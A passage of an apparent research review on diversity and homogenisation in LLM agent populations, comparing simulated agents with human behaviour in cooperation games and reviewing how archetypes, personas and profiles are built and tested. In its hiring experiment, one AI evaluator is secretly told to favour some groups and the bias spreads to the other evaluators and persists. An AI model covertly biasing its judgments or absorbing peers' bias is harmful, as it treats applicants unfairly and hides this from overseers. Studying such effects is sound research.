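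They also varied whether each agent held one value or two compatible ones, while keeping the range of values in the group similar. Groups of two-value agents proposed 20–30% more high-quality rules. Variety within each agent, and not only between agents, may therefore help, but the two-value agents also had richer personas to draw on, which could explain some of the difference.

The measures mostly capture what agents talked about. An agent that has just read a story about fairness has an obvious topic, while an agent without one tends to make small talk. The rules they wrote differed modestly. Nearly 90% of the rules from groups without values appealed to consensus and the common good, compared with 80% from groups with values, which proposed more rules about individual rights and fair procedure. A group of 30 proposes 60 rules, so a gap of ten percentage points would be about six rules.

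Huang and colleagues found that scores kept rising up to the most diverse groups, though the gain from moderate to full diversity was smaller than the gain from none to moderate. They state in the abstract that extreme diversity brings instability, but their results do not support this, and they do not report a measure of instability.

Which values agents hold may matter more than how many different values there are. *Human Values Matter* (2026) describes simulated communities that became more stable when every agent was given certain values and less stable when every agent was given others, including tradition. The effect of changing the share of agents with a value also depended on the value. These comparisons did not hold the agents' average disposition constant.

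### Social roles and specialist models

Changing the model can give agents different beliefs before they talk to anyone. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, compared this with changing only an agent's role, such as "chemist" or "financial analyst". They placed 48 agents in a network and asked them to label a medical statement as correct, incorrect or neither. For ten rounds, each agent saw its neighbours' roles and how many of them agreed, disagreed or were unsure, then answered again. The researchers measured beliefs from the probabilities the model assigned to each answer.

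All 15 models had 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3 family. One was a generalist, and developers had trained the other 14 further for fields such as medicine, mathematics and computer security. The study tested 20 statements, half of them true, and 32 networks in 2,560 runs. In the table, agreement is the share of agents that gave the most common answer.

| Population | Agreement at the start | Agreement at the end | Average change in belief per round |
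|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists, all with the same role | 100% | 99% | 0.03 |
| Generalists with random roles | 93% | 97% | 0.06 |
| Generalist and specialists with random roles | 70% | 88% | 0.12 |
| Generalist and specialists with matching roles | 72% | 86% | 0.12 |

Giving agents different roles made them change their answers more, but mostly back and forth. Each agent's net change over the ten rounds was 47% of its total movement, compared with 97% without different roles.

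Savcisens and colleagues compare effects using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. Adding roles increased the change in agreement by d = 0.41, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). Adding specialists increased it by a further d = 1.41. Giving specialists roles that matched their training had no significant effect (d = −0.29, p = 0.19).

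These figures exaggerate the gap between roles and specialists, because 65% of the generalist populations with random roles began in complete agreement and could not rise further. On average, interaction removed about half of the initial disagreement in the populations with roles and 50–60% of it in those with specialists. Specialists mainly created more disagreement at the start, and some of it remained. About one agent in eight still dissented at the end in the populations with specialists, compared with one in thirty among generalists with roles.

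Initial disagreement was also higher because the researchers deliberately included statements on which the medical model and the others differed. On ordinary medical questions, the specialists might agree more.

In populations with specialists, neighbours followed some agents more consistently than others. When roles were random, persistent differences between agents explained 5.8% of the variation in influence in populations with specialists and 0.8% in populations with only generalists. Even with specialists, these differences were far too small to amount to a fixed hierarchy of leaders and followers.

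Half of the networks linked agents at random. The other half began as a ring of neighbours, with some links then moved at random. In the populations with specialists and random roles, agreement rose by 19 percentage points in the random networks and 17 in the rings. The specialists' effect on agreement differed between the two network types by d = 0.25, about a sixth of the effect itself, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When the researchers compared all the single-model populations with all the populations containing specialists, a difference of about the same size was significant (p = 0.005). Network structure therefore seems to change the size of the effect slightly, but not its direction.

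The researchers also fitted simple statistical models to the runs. In populations with specialists, a model that used only an agent's current answer predicted the level of agreement with an average error of 24 to 27 percentage points. Adding the share of the whole population that held each answer reduced the error to 7 to 9 points. Adding information about neighbours and each agent's language model did not reduce the error further, but it did help predict individual agents' final answers.

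The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each type of population, so each model's estimates already reflected the effects of composition. They did not test whether a model fitted to generalists could predict what happens among specialists with the same initial shares of answers. The result therefore does not establish that the average is enough to predict the group's outcome, though it may look that way.

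### Reviewers that converge

Agents also converged in tests that were more like office work. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied teams that wrote code, assessed job applicants and reviewed scientific papers over five rounds. In most teams, all the agents ran on one model but had different roles. The four code reviewers, for example, looked at security, efficiency, correctness and readability. The researchers tested nine recent open models and ran each team ten times.

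They measured homogenisation in three ways. Conformity means that the variance of the agents' scores falls from one round to the next, polarisation that the average score moves towards either end of the scale, and inertia that the average changes less in each round than in the one before. Variance fell by about half or more in most teams, and the last change in the average was usually less than a fifth of the first. Polarisation was weaker, with the average moving up to half a point towards an end of the scale.

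None of these measures alone shows that something has gone wrong, because a panel that corrected its mistakes and settled on the right answer would also show conformity and inertia. In coding, the generator revises the program after each round, so higher scores could reflect better code. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also examined the consequences in each task.

The teams completed 280 programs chosen to elicit security mistakes, and a scanning tool checked the results. Review reduced the overall rate of vulnerabilities by up to half. But among programs the reviewers considered fit to use, some types of vulnerability became more common from round to round. Several models shared these blind spots, such as missing flaws that let an attacker redirect users to another website. Ganesh and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the generator adding more of these flaws and partly to reviewers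 becoming overconfident.

In a hiring experiment, four AI evaluators scored 200 résumés, each in 40 versions with hobbies, languages and activities that hinted at different genders and ethnic groups. The researchers told one evaluator to secretly favour some groups for two rounds, then removed the instruction. The bias spread to the other evaluators and remained after the instruction was gone. By then the panel had the same models and prompts as an unbiased panel, and so the same composition and average prompted disposition, but its scores differed because of what the agents had already read. In a further test with one model, bias in the early rounds affected the final scores much more than the same bias in later rounds.

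**Peer review.** The panels reviewed 1,950 submissions to a machine-learning conference. The gap between the average scores of different research areas widened over the rounds, and different models favoured and penalised the same areas. These scoring patterns could be unfair or could reflect real differences in quality between the submissions, which the experiment did not measure independently.

### A second sample or a second model

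Ganesh and colleagues found that two simple remedies, running the same model again and combining models from different developers, did not remove the problems. Whether these remedies should help depends on the pattern of errors behind a model's average error rate. Suppose that two models each miss 30% of security flaws, and that a flaw gets through only if two independent reviewers both miss it.

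| Pattern of errors | Flaws that two copies of one model miss | Flaws that one copy of each model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Either model has a 30% chance of missing any flaw | 9% | 9% |
| Both models always miss the same 30% of flaws | 30% | 30% |
| Each model always misses a different 30% of flaws | 30% | 0% |

A second sample from the same model helps if misses are random, and a sample from a second model helps more only if the models miss different flaws. The calculation is the same as for matching answers in the naming experiment. If m_A(x) and m_B(x) are the two models' chances of missing flaw x, the rate at which both members of a mixed pair miss a flaw is lower than the average rate for the two same-model pairs by half the average of (m_A(x) − m_B(x))². Under these assumptions, mixing never does worse than the same-model average, but it gains nothing if both models are equally likely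 to miss each flaw.

Ganesh and colleagues' results look most like the second row. Across the ten runs, the code and scores varied, but the same weaknesses recurred. In mixed teams too, some vulnerabilities became more common, biased evaluators influenced their teammates, and gaps between research areas grew.

Among the mixed teams, however, only the hiring panels gave every evaluator a different model, and they tested how a deliberate bias spreads. In the coding test, one model wrote the program and all the reviewers ran on a second. This tests whether a reviewer from one model family catches another family's mistakes, but not whether reviewers from several families would catch more between them. In peer review, all three reviewers again ran on one model, while the author and the meta-reviewer ran on others. Problems that persist in a mixed team may also be smaller than they would be in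 an unmixed one.

Models can disagree often and still share many errors, so these results need not conflict with those of Savcisens and colleagues, in which different models had different beliefs. Suppose two models each misjudge 6 of 20 true-or-false statements, and 3 of those errors are the same. They disagree on 6 statements, or 30%, but are both wrong on 3, compared with an average of 1.8 if their errors were independent.

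The two studies also used very different models. Ganesh and colleagues combined general-purpose and coding models built for similar work, so they are more likely to share strengths and weaknesses. The models in the belief study were small and narrowly specialised, and some of their disagreement came from poor answers. Before any discussion, the coding and mathematics models labelled every statement as correct, and one model trained to imitate human users chose "neither" for 80% of them. The generalist judged 70% of the statements correctly at the start, while the populations with specialists averaged only 60%.

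## Simulated populations that match human averages but not human types

The reasons agents differ matter even more when researchers use them as cheap substitutes for human participants. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) counts fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 that directly compared language models with people in strategic games, and each reported at least one measured difference. A simulated population can still match the human average, but we need to know how people differ from one another before we can judge how useful that match is.

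### Types of human contributor

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured this in a public goods game. The 44 participants played in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and every token put in the common pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player in the group. Participants first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would do. They then stated in a table how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20.

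Afterwards, a die roll selected one member of each group, whose contribution came from their table. The other three paid their ordinary contributions. Any entry in a player's table could therefore cost that player real money, and nobody could build a reputation with a generous entry because the game was played only once.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the procedure with 140 people and found a similar mix.

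| Type | Response to others' contributions | 44 people | 140 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | contributes more when others do | 50% | 55% |
| Free rider | always contributes nothing | 30% | 23% |
| Hump-shaped | contributes more up to a point, then less | 14% | 12% |
| Other | no clear pattern, or a small fixed amount | 7% | 10% |

Most conditional cooperators did not fully match the others' contributions. In the first experiment, only four of the 22 conditional cooperators always contributed exactly the others' average, and only 12% of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were above it.

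Fischbacher and colleagues used these responses to explain why contributions usually decline when people play repeatedly. Free riders pull the average down, conditional cooperators respond by contributing less, and this lowers the average again. In the later experiment, participants also played ten rounds in groups that changed every time, and contributions fell in all six sessions. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the process, contributions fell even without free riders, in populations made up entirely of people who only partly matched others' contributions.

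The mix of types can affect how fast contributions decline even when the average disposition is the same. In one group of four, three players start at 20 tokens and each then matches the average of the other three members, while the fourth player always contributes nothing. In a second group, all four start at 15 and then contribute 75% of the others' average. In both groups, the average starting contribution is 15 tokens, and players' average response is 0.75 tokens for each token in the others' average. By the fifth round, the average contribution is 3.0 tokens in the mixed group and 4.7 in the homogeneous one.

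Contributions fall faster in the mixed group because each conditional cooperator matches an average that excludes their own high contribution. In a large population where new groups form every round, this effect disappears, and contributions in both populations fall by an average of 25% per round. The average response is then enough to predict the average contribution, but only because every response in the example is linear.

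### A prisoner's dilemma with 625 players

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues compared language-model agents with people in a large networked Prisoner's Dilemma. In the human experiment, which some of the same researchers had run years earlier, each participant chose each round whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to all their neighbours. Participants earned 7 units from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 if only the neighbour cooperated, and nothing if the neighbour defected.

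The researchers used two networks, a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each and an irregular network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In a control condition, players' neighbours changed every round. The agents saw their neighbours' previous choices and payoffs, as the human participants had, and the prompt described these neighbours as human.

Nine open-weight models produced very different levels of cooperation on the lattice. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose a version of Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average was closest to the human one. As in the human experiment, its agents' cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the two fixed networks ended up with similar levels. Because the researchers selected the model for its match on the lattice, its agreement with the human results there is weaker evidence than agreement by a model chosen beforehand.

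| Network | People: average | People: standard deviation | Agents: average | Agents: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Irregular, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Irregular, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

The averages match only loosely, differing by 4 to 9 percentage points, and the spread between individuals differs more. If all agents cooperate independently with the same probability p in each of T rounds, chance alone gives their cooperation rates a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/T). With p = 0.291 and T = 50, this is 6.4 percentage points, close to the 6.9 among agents on the lattice. These agents may therefore have hardly differed in disposition, whereas the people clearly did.

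On the irregular network with fixed neighbours, the agents varied almost as much as people did. Unlike people's differences, the agents' differences probably came mainly from their positions in the network, since they all ran on the same model with nearly the same prompt. When the neighbours changed every round, the agents' standard deviation fell to 8.9 points, while people's rose to 20.9.

The narrow spread remained when the researchers gave each agent on the lattice a random sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, and when they switched the model to Qwen3 32B. Describing the agents as students or giving them a gender changed little.

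### Distance from a population of identical players

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance. For two populations of equal size, this means ranking each by cooperation rate, pairing members of the same rank, and averaging the gaps between them. If two people cooperate at rates of 0.2 and 0.8 and two agents both cooperate at 0.5, the averages are equal but the distance is 0.3.

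They also simulated a null population in which every player cooperates independently at the average human rate. This population matches the human average, but all its players follow the same rule, so its distance from the human population shows how much a match in the average leaves out.

| Network | Language-model agents | With 20% random agents | Null population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | more than 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
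| Irregular, fixed neighbours | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.074 |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.125 |
| Irregular, changing neighbours | 0.109 | 0.093 | 0.126 |

The language-model population was further from the people than the null population was in two of the four conditions. This comparison somewhat favours the null population, because it is set to the human average and a population's distance from the people can never be smaller than the difference between their averages. On the irregular network with fixed neighbours, that difference is 0.091, which accounts for the agents' whole distance from the people. The agents there cooperated too little, rather than varying too little.

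On the fixed lattice, the best simulation was about as far from real people as the null population of identical players, whose distance was 0.085. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suggest, based on this similarity, that independent choices around a shared average can largely explain human variation there. The figures do not support this, because if people had behaved like the null population, its distance from them would have been close to zero.

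### What random agents repair

Some people in the original experiment may have played without a stable strategy. To imitate them, the researchers replaced a fifth of the language-model agents with agents that cooperated or defected at random. The correlation between the simulated and human populations' round-to-round changes then rose on both fixed networks, from 0.28 to 0.47 on the lattice and from 0.15 to 0.34 on the irregular network. The distribution of cooperation rates also moved closer to the human one in three of the four conditions.

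On the fixed lattice, people repeated their previous choice 64% of the time and language-model agents 58%. When a fifth of the agents chose at random, the figure for the whole population was 63%. Random agents repeat a choice only half the time, so the language-model agents must have repeated theirs about 67% of the time. This would happen if they cooperated less often once some of their neighbours played at random, so adding random agents probably changed the others' behaviour as well as the mix of agents.

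The conditional responses improved less. Human participants were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just done so. This relationship was roughly linear, with separate lines for participants who had themselves cooperated in the previous round and those who had defected. The agents' responses were often steeper and were not linear. On the fixed lattice, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated. For agents that had just cooperated, the typical error in the probability of cooperating again was 0.40, and adding random agents reduced it only to 0.26.

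Part of that improvement may come from pooling, because random agents ignore their neighbours and so flatten the population's combined response even if no language-model agent changes its rule. If the other agents still cooperated 29% of the time, random agents would also make up about 30% of those that had just cooperated, which helps explain why the error fell most in that group.

A simulated population can match the average human cooperation rate even when its agents are the wrong types. When the researchers varied the share of random agents, which choose by coin flip, on the lattice, the simulated cooperation rate followed the human average over time most closely at 60% random agents. The error was about half that of a population without random agents.

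### Sixteen personalities that average one half

Agents that choose at random can also match the average cooperation rate of a population whose members differ strongly. In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) gave agents the 16 personalities of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into types. Every pair of types played ten Prisoner's Dilemma games of 20 rounds. The agents cooperated 49.0% of the time, compared with 50.2% for agents that chose at random.

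The persona average combines the eight types that the questionnaire classes as Feeling, which cooperated 76% of the time, with the eight Thinking types, which cooperated 22% of the time. The standard deviation of cooperation rates was 0.306 for persona agents and 0.034 for random ones, but this contrast may be exaggerated. For an agent that flips a coin each round, the cooperation rate in a single 20-round game has a standard deviation of 0.11. Averaging over ten games lowers this to about 0.035, and the published figure for random agents seems to be such an average. If the persona figure comes from single games, it should be compared with 0.11 instead.

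The payoffs were similar too: persona agents earned 43.4 points per game and random ones 45.1. The slightly lower cooperation rate explains only about 0.5 points of the gap. The rest could arise if partners' choices matched more often than chance. In this game, a pair earns 6 points in a round of mutual cooperation, 2 in a round of mutual defection and 5 when only one player cooperates. Replacing two one-sided rounds with one round of mutual cooperation and one of mutual defection therefore lowers the pair's total by 2 points without changing the cooperation rate. Agents could see each other's personality types, which they could have used to match their choices.

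Qiu then placed 50 agents in networks, with a uniform mix of personalities. Both players cooperated in 48% of interactions on a regular network, where everyone had four neighbours, and in 37% on a network with many random shortcuts. Both networks were meant to have the same average disposition and composition, so the difference suggests that who meets whom also matters. In the human experiment, the shape of the network made little difference, although the payoffs and networks differed from Qiu's.

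Qiu's explanation is that tight clusters protect cooperators and that shortcuts expose them to exploitation. This can't account for the whole result, because the regular network was the least clustered of those tested. Its clustering coefficient, which measures how often an agent's neighbours are each other's neighbours, was 0.09, compared with 0.14 on the network with many shortcuts and 0.34 on one with few.

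Qiu also assigned one personality to the five best-connected agents on a network with a few highly connected hubs. Mutual cooperation was 44% when personalities were random, 67.5% when the hubs had a cooperative type and 28% when they had an uncooperative one. Assigning a personality to the hubs changes the population's average and composition as well as its arrangement. But judging by the two-player games, replacing five typical agents with five Feeling types raises the average cooperation rate by only about 3 points, so the hubs' positions probably explain much of the effect. Swapping the positions of existing agents would test this without changing the average.

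All the main results come from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. Qiu chose it because some other models exaggerated the personalities and others made them more alike, so the spread among personalities depends partly on the choice of model. The gap between Thinking and Feeling types also appeared with Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, although both models cooperated less overall.

### One type of agent

Without personas, nearly all agents can be the same type. After the extraction game in *Same Method, Different Task*, agents filled in a table like Fischbacher and colleagues', stating how much they would take from a shared stock for each average amount taken by others. When payoffs had no lasting consequences, 92% of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, 100% of Llama 4 Maverick agents and 95% of Amazon Nova Pro agents were the type that takes less when others take more. When agents had to keep a reserve above zero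 to stay in the game, the share fell to 51% for Nova but was at least 96% for the other two. None of the agents were free riders in any condition.

The researchers caution that their human baseline comes from a different game, in which people contribute to a pot instead of taking from a stock. They also acknowledge that heavy extraction harmed nobody else, so the absence of free riders is weak evidence.

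In an extraction game, a human conditional cooperator would take more when others take more. At most 5% of agents did this when payoffs had no lasting consequences. The most common type of agent compensates by taking less when others take more. The study treats this as the counterpart of human conditional cooperation because both look cooperative, but the two responses are opposites, so the agents differ from people more than the study's classification suggests.

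*Same Method, Different Task* attributes the uniformity to training on text, which describes conflicts of interest without giving a model any stake in them. An alternative explanation is that one model with one prompt produces a narrow range of answers. The paper proposes testing this by giving agents varied personas, which should produce free riders only if the alternative explanation is right. Qiu's Thinking types cooperated only 22% of the time, which gives that explanation some support, although they come from another game and a much smaller model.

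### One peak at any temperature

More randomness does not make up for missing types. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects others to average 50 picks 33, one who expects others to pick 33 picks 22, and so on. Researchers call these steps levels of reasoning. People's choices spread over several levels and average about 37.

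Each model's choices clustered at one or two numbers. Raising the temperature generally widened the spread around the main peak but did not produce agents at other levels. A wider peak could match the human standard deviation without containing any of the human types. The largest model chose about 44.4 at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 0.0014.

In a repeated public goods game, people reduced their contributions by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, while models of every size raised theirs slightly on average. Yet when Teo asked the largest model how much it would contribute at each level of others' contributions, its answers rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each additional token from others, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 that Teo gives for human conditional cooperators.

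Teo concludes that the models respond to others' contributions much as people do, but don't update that response during play. A human-like slope, meaning how much a player's contribution rises with the others' average, can also produce steady contributions. If everyone contributes a + s·x, where s is the slope and x is the others' average, contributions settle at a/(1 − s). With s = 0.6, they fall towards zero if a = 0 but settle at 20 tokens if a = 8, so contributions in two populations with the same slope can move in opposite directions.

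The study is a working draft about a single older family of models, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Larger models may also handle the end of a game differently. Teo's largest model contributed about as much as usual in the final round at all but one temperature. In the extraction game, when payoffs had no lasting consequences, Claude agents took 17.7 units more in the last period than in the middle of the game.

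### When partners or rules change

Suppose three groups of four players each contribute an average of 10 tokens per player. In the first group, everyone matches the others' average. In the second, everyone always contributes 10. In the third, everyone compensates for the others by contributing 20 minus their average. Before anything changes, an observer sees every player in all three groups contribute 10 tokens.

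If a free rider replaces one member of each group, the matching players' contributions shrink by a third each round and approach zero. The constant players contribute as before, so their group's average falls to 7.5. The compensating players end up contributing 12 each, which gives their group an average of 9. If people mostly match and the agents that represent them mostly compensate, the simulation will badly underestimate the damage from a free rider, even though it matched the human average before the free rider joined.

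In the networked Prisoner's Dilemma, making neighbours change every round on the irregular network lowered human cooperation from 40.5% to 32.2% but raised the agents' cooperation from 31.4% to 36.1%. The simulation would therefore have predicted the wrong direction of change, even though the agents' average was closer to the human one with changing neighbours on this network than in any of the other three conditions. On the lattice, the same change lowered cooperation for both people and agents. The agents' figures come from single runs, although 20 repeated runs on the fixed networks gave consistent results.

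Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that a matched average can be informative for forecasting only total cooperation under conditions close to the original experiment. It describes how much people cooperate with those payoffs, partners and rules. If any of these change, predicting the result requires evidence that the agents also respond to the change as people do. This applies whether researchers restore human variation with random agents, personas or a combination of several models.

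## How to build and test a mixed population

Anyone who wants simulated agents to vary as people do must decide which types to include, how many of each, and what to write in each agent's prompt. These choices are limited by cost, since calling a model separately for every agent and decision soon becomes too expensive in a large population.

### One archetype for thousands of residents

Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models*, simulated all 8.4 million residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. Residents had to decide whether to isolate at home and whether to work. The researchers grouped residents into archetypes, each a combination of the characteristics in the prompt, such as age group, gender, income band and location. They asked GPT-3.5 the same yes-or-no question several times for each archetype, rather than asking about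 each resident, and used the share of yes answers as a probability. The simulation then used that probability to draw a separate decision for each resident of the archetype. One decision for the whole population took about 400 queries, or one for every 21,000 residents.

These archetypes are demographic groups, but elsewhere in this report an archetype is a way of responding to situations and partners. Two demographic groups may respond in the same way, and a single group may contain both free riders and conditional cooperators.

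The method's validation results are mixed. Chopra and colleagues compared simulated willingness to work with official data on labour-force participation, and the two moved in the same direction in three of the city's five boroughs. The match improved when the prompt also described case numbers and stimulus payments. They then compared how well three kinds of simulation forecast unemployment and infections, allowing at most 300 model queries per step.

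| Agents | Population simulated | Unemployment error | Infection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| One query per agent | 300, scaled up | 57.0 | 4,312 |

The archetypes did best, but the comparison does not show that having many of them helped. The rule-based agents lacked the model's decisions about work and isolation, and the individually queried agents made up a far smaller population. A test of whether variety helped would keep the average the same by having all 8.4 million residents draw from one city-wide probability.

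Letting one archetype stand for many people also removes lasting differences between them. Suppose 1,000 residents share an archetype that goes to work with probability 0.5 each week. About 500 work in any given week, the same as if half of them always worked and half never did. But after ten weeks, about 999 of the simulated residents will have been to work at least once, compared with 500 in the population with fixed habits. For an infectious disease, this could greatly change how many people are ever exposed.

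Everyone in an archetype also shares any error in its estimated probability. In their first validation test, Chopra and colleagues used three queries per archetype, so the estimate could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the true probability is 0.5, all three answers agree a quarter of the time, which makes the estimate 0 or 1 and everyone in the archetype act the same way. With six queries, this happens about 3% of the time. The researchers found that GPT-3.5 performed much better with more queries, and acknowledge that archetypes may not capture all differences between individuals.

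A follow-up paper, *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025), lets agents change archetype during a simulation, for example when they lose a job or fall ill. It also suggests defining archetypes partly by a baseline tendency to comply with health measures. This would restore some lasting differences between agents, if researchers have data on how compliance varies.

### More detail in the prompt

Demographic prompts may produce very little variety. In *Restoring Heterogeneity in LLM-based Social Simulation*, Qin, Li and Cheng (2026) used audience segmentation, a method from communication research that divides the public into groups with similar attitudes. They surveyed 594 Americans about climate change and sorted them into six segments, from "alarmed" to "dismissive". Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, then answered three of the survey questions on a seven-point scale, using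 six different sets of information about each respondent.

The table averages the two models' results. Spread within segments is the standard deviation of answers, and distance between segments measures how much their distributions of answers differ.

| Information in the prompt | Spread within segments | Distance between segments |
|---|---|---|
| None: actual respondents | 1.19 | 0.19 |
| Five demographic facts | 0.24 | 0.03 |
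| Demographics and 15 items chosen from theory | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Demographics and 59 items chosen from theory | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 15 items chosen by a statistical algorithm | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Answers to an established 15-question survey | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Answers to its four-question version | 0.74 | 0.15 |

Given only demographics, Mixtral gave almost the same answer for everyone in a segment, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Adding 15 relevant items made the answers more varied, but expanding to 59 made them more uniform again. No set of information reproduced the full human spread within segments.

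With the 15 statistically chosen items, the differences between segments were too small for Llama (a distance of 0.11) and too large for Mixtral (0.25). These errors offset each other, so the average misleadingly suggests that the items reproduce the distance almost perfectly.

Qin and colleagues tested separate survey answers, not agents that react to one another. A prompt that reproduces the right spread of opinions may still produce the wrong responses to a free rider.

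### Profiles drawn from earlier games

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, started from records of 3,691 participants in 366 public goods games, each with different rules. A language model scored each participant from 0 to 10 on up to 30 features, such as how readily the person made promises, and cited the evidence for each score. It left out any feature that the record could not support.

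The researchers then gave these profiles to simulated players and kept only the features that made simulated group earnings more like human ones. The most useful feature was withdrawal after adverse peer behaviour, meaning how sharply someone cuts their contributions after others free ride or cause conflict. Like the conditional cooperation that simulated populations often lack, this feature describes how a player responds to partners rather than how generous the player is on average.

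To validate the profiles, Na and colleagues simulated 250 games with new participants and 40 new sets of rules. They compared whole distributions of group earnings, scoring them on a scale where 0 was an uninformed baseline and 100 was the match expected from another sample of people.

| Information given to the simulated players | Score |
|---|---|
| No profile | −1.0 |
| Withdrawal after adverse peer behaviour | 65.5 |
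| The same feature and understanding of the rules | 59.0 |
| Every feature the record supported | 62.5 |
| General-purpose personas, three collections | 18.6, −1.5 and −8.7 |

The differences between the three behavioural profiles are small enough to be due to chance, so the extra features brought no clear benefit. But even the one-feature profile includes supporting evidence as well as a score, and that evidence can list a participant's past contributions.

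It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from variety, because none of the conditions in the table gives every player the same average profile. Such a control would show whether the players need to differ or whether mentioning withdrawal is enough to make the model behave more like people.

Profiles can make predictions worse when researchers use them in a different kind of game. Na and colleagues also built profiles from a game in which two players each request a sum of money and get a bonus for asking for slightly less than the other. When they used the best of these profiles to simulate public goods games, the score fell to −68.0, much worse than with no profile. Within the money-request game, the best profile raised the score for the overall distribution of requests from 12.2 to 73.5. But the simulated population made roughly the right requests under the wrong payoff rules, so predictions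 for individual rules were worse than with no profile.

The selected features also changed when Na and colleagues used different models to write or read the profiles, so they do not claim that the profiles measure stable personality traits.

### Choosing the outcome and measuring responses

These validation results show how closely simulations match human data. To find out whether composition itself matters, a tester needs a same-average comparison.

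The tester should first choose one collective outcome, such as total payoff, the share of groups that reach a target, or the worst result in a hundred runs. This choice determines which differences are worth testing. For example, composition can change the worst result without changing the average. Choosing before seeing any results also stops the tester from picking whichever measure happens to show a difference.

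Next, the tester measures how each agent responds to varied partners. In a group of four, the tester places the agent with three scripted partners, of whom none, one, two or all three cooperate. At least one script should change partway through, for example from cooperation to defection and back, to show whether the agent stops cooperating and whether it resumes. Willis and colleagues carried out a more exhaustive version of this step when they computed behavioural fingerprints for strategies written as code.

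Each measurement needs to be repeated because a model can answer the same prompt differently from one call to the next. If an agent cooperates half the time, an estimate of its cooperation rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 independent calls and 5 points with 100.

### Why equal prompt scores are not enough

The tester then compares each agent's responses with those of the same model without a persona, to check that the persona prompts changed behaviour. Personas that produce the same responses count as one type.

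Even when prompts change how agents behave, cooperation may not rise in proportion to the prompts' scores. Suppose prompts with cooperativeness scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 produce measured cooperation rates of 10%, 60% and 80%. A half-and-half mix of 0.2 and 0.8 has the same average score as a population where every agent has a score of 0.5, but it cooperates 45% of the time instead of 60%. If the mixed population does worse, its lower average cooperation rate could fully explain the difference.

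To match the measured averages, the tester could give five sevenths of the mixed population the 0.8 prompt and the rest the 0.2 prompt. The population then cooperates 60% of the time, although its average prompt score rises to 0.63. The tester could instead look for a single prompt that makes every agent in the homogeneous population cooperate 45% of the time.

### Lasting differences and lucky draws

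A tester who chooses agents by their measured behaviour can also mistake luck for a difference in disposition. Suppose 100 identical agents each cooperate with probability 0.5, and the tester observes 20 decisions from each. By luck, about six agents will cooperate at least 14 times, and about six others will cooperate no more than six times. If the tester labels these two groups cooperators and defectors, they are treating identical agents as a mixed population. Measuring the selected agents again with fresh calls would reveal the mistake, because both groups would then cooperate about half the time.

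The tester can also estimate how much of the spread is real. If agents' average cooperation rate is m and each rate comes from r independent calls in the same situation, then

variance of lasting differences = (observed variance − m(1 − m)/r) / (1 − 1/r).

With m = 0.5, r = 20 and an observed standard deviation of 0.15, the variance of the lasting differences is (0.0225 − 0.0125)/0.95, or about 0.0105. Their standard deviation is therefore about 0.10, and random variation between calls accounts for the rest of the observed variance.

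This formula doesn't work for decisions made in a live group, because those decisions are not independent. An agent surrounded by defectors may defect for the whole run, which can look like a personal tendency even if any other agent would have done the same in its position.

*Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026) simulated 22 cars on a ring road 230 metres long. GLM-4-Flash controlled every car with the same prompt. Every half second, the model chose how much each car should speed up or slow down, while a rule-based safety system prevented collisions. The cars started evenly spaced and at the same speed, but soon formed stop-and-go waves. When only the rule-based system drove, traffic stayed smooth.

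Cars in nearly the same situation often made opposite choices. At one point in a run, two cars that were each about five metres behind the car ahead slowed slightly, while a third in a similar position sped up. In 17.8% of the decision cycles in that run, at least one car chose to speed up while another in a similar situation chose to slow down.

These differences could come from lasting tendencies in individual cars or from random variation between model calls. Qi and Guan first compared each car's average speed adjustment within a run. The averages differed between cars, but the variation between individual decisions was up to 4.8 times as large. Qi and Guan then checked whether each car's tendency to speed up or slow down persisted between runs, and found that none of the 22 cars kept the same direction of bias across five runs.

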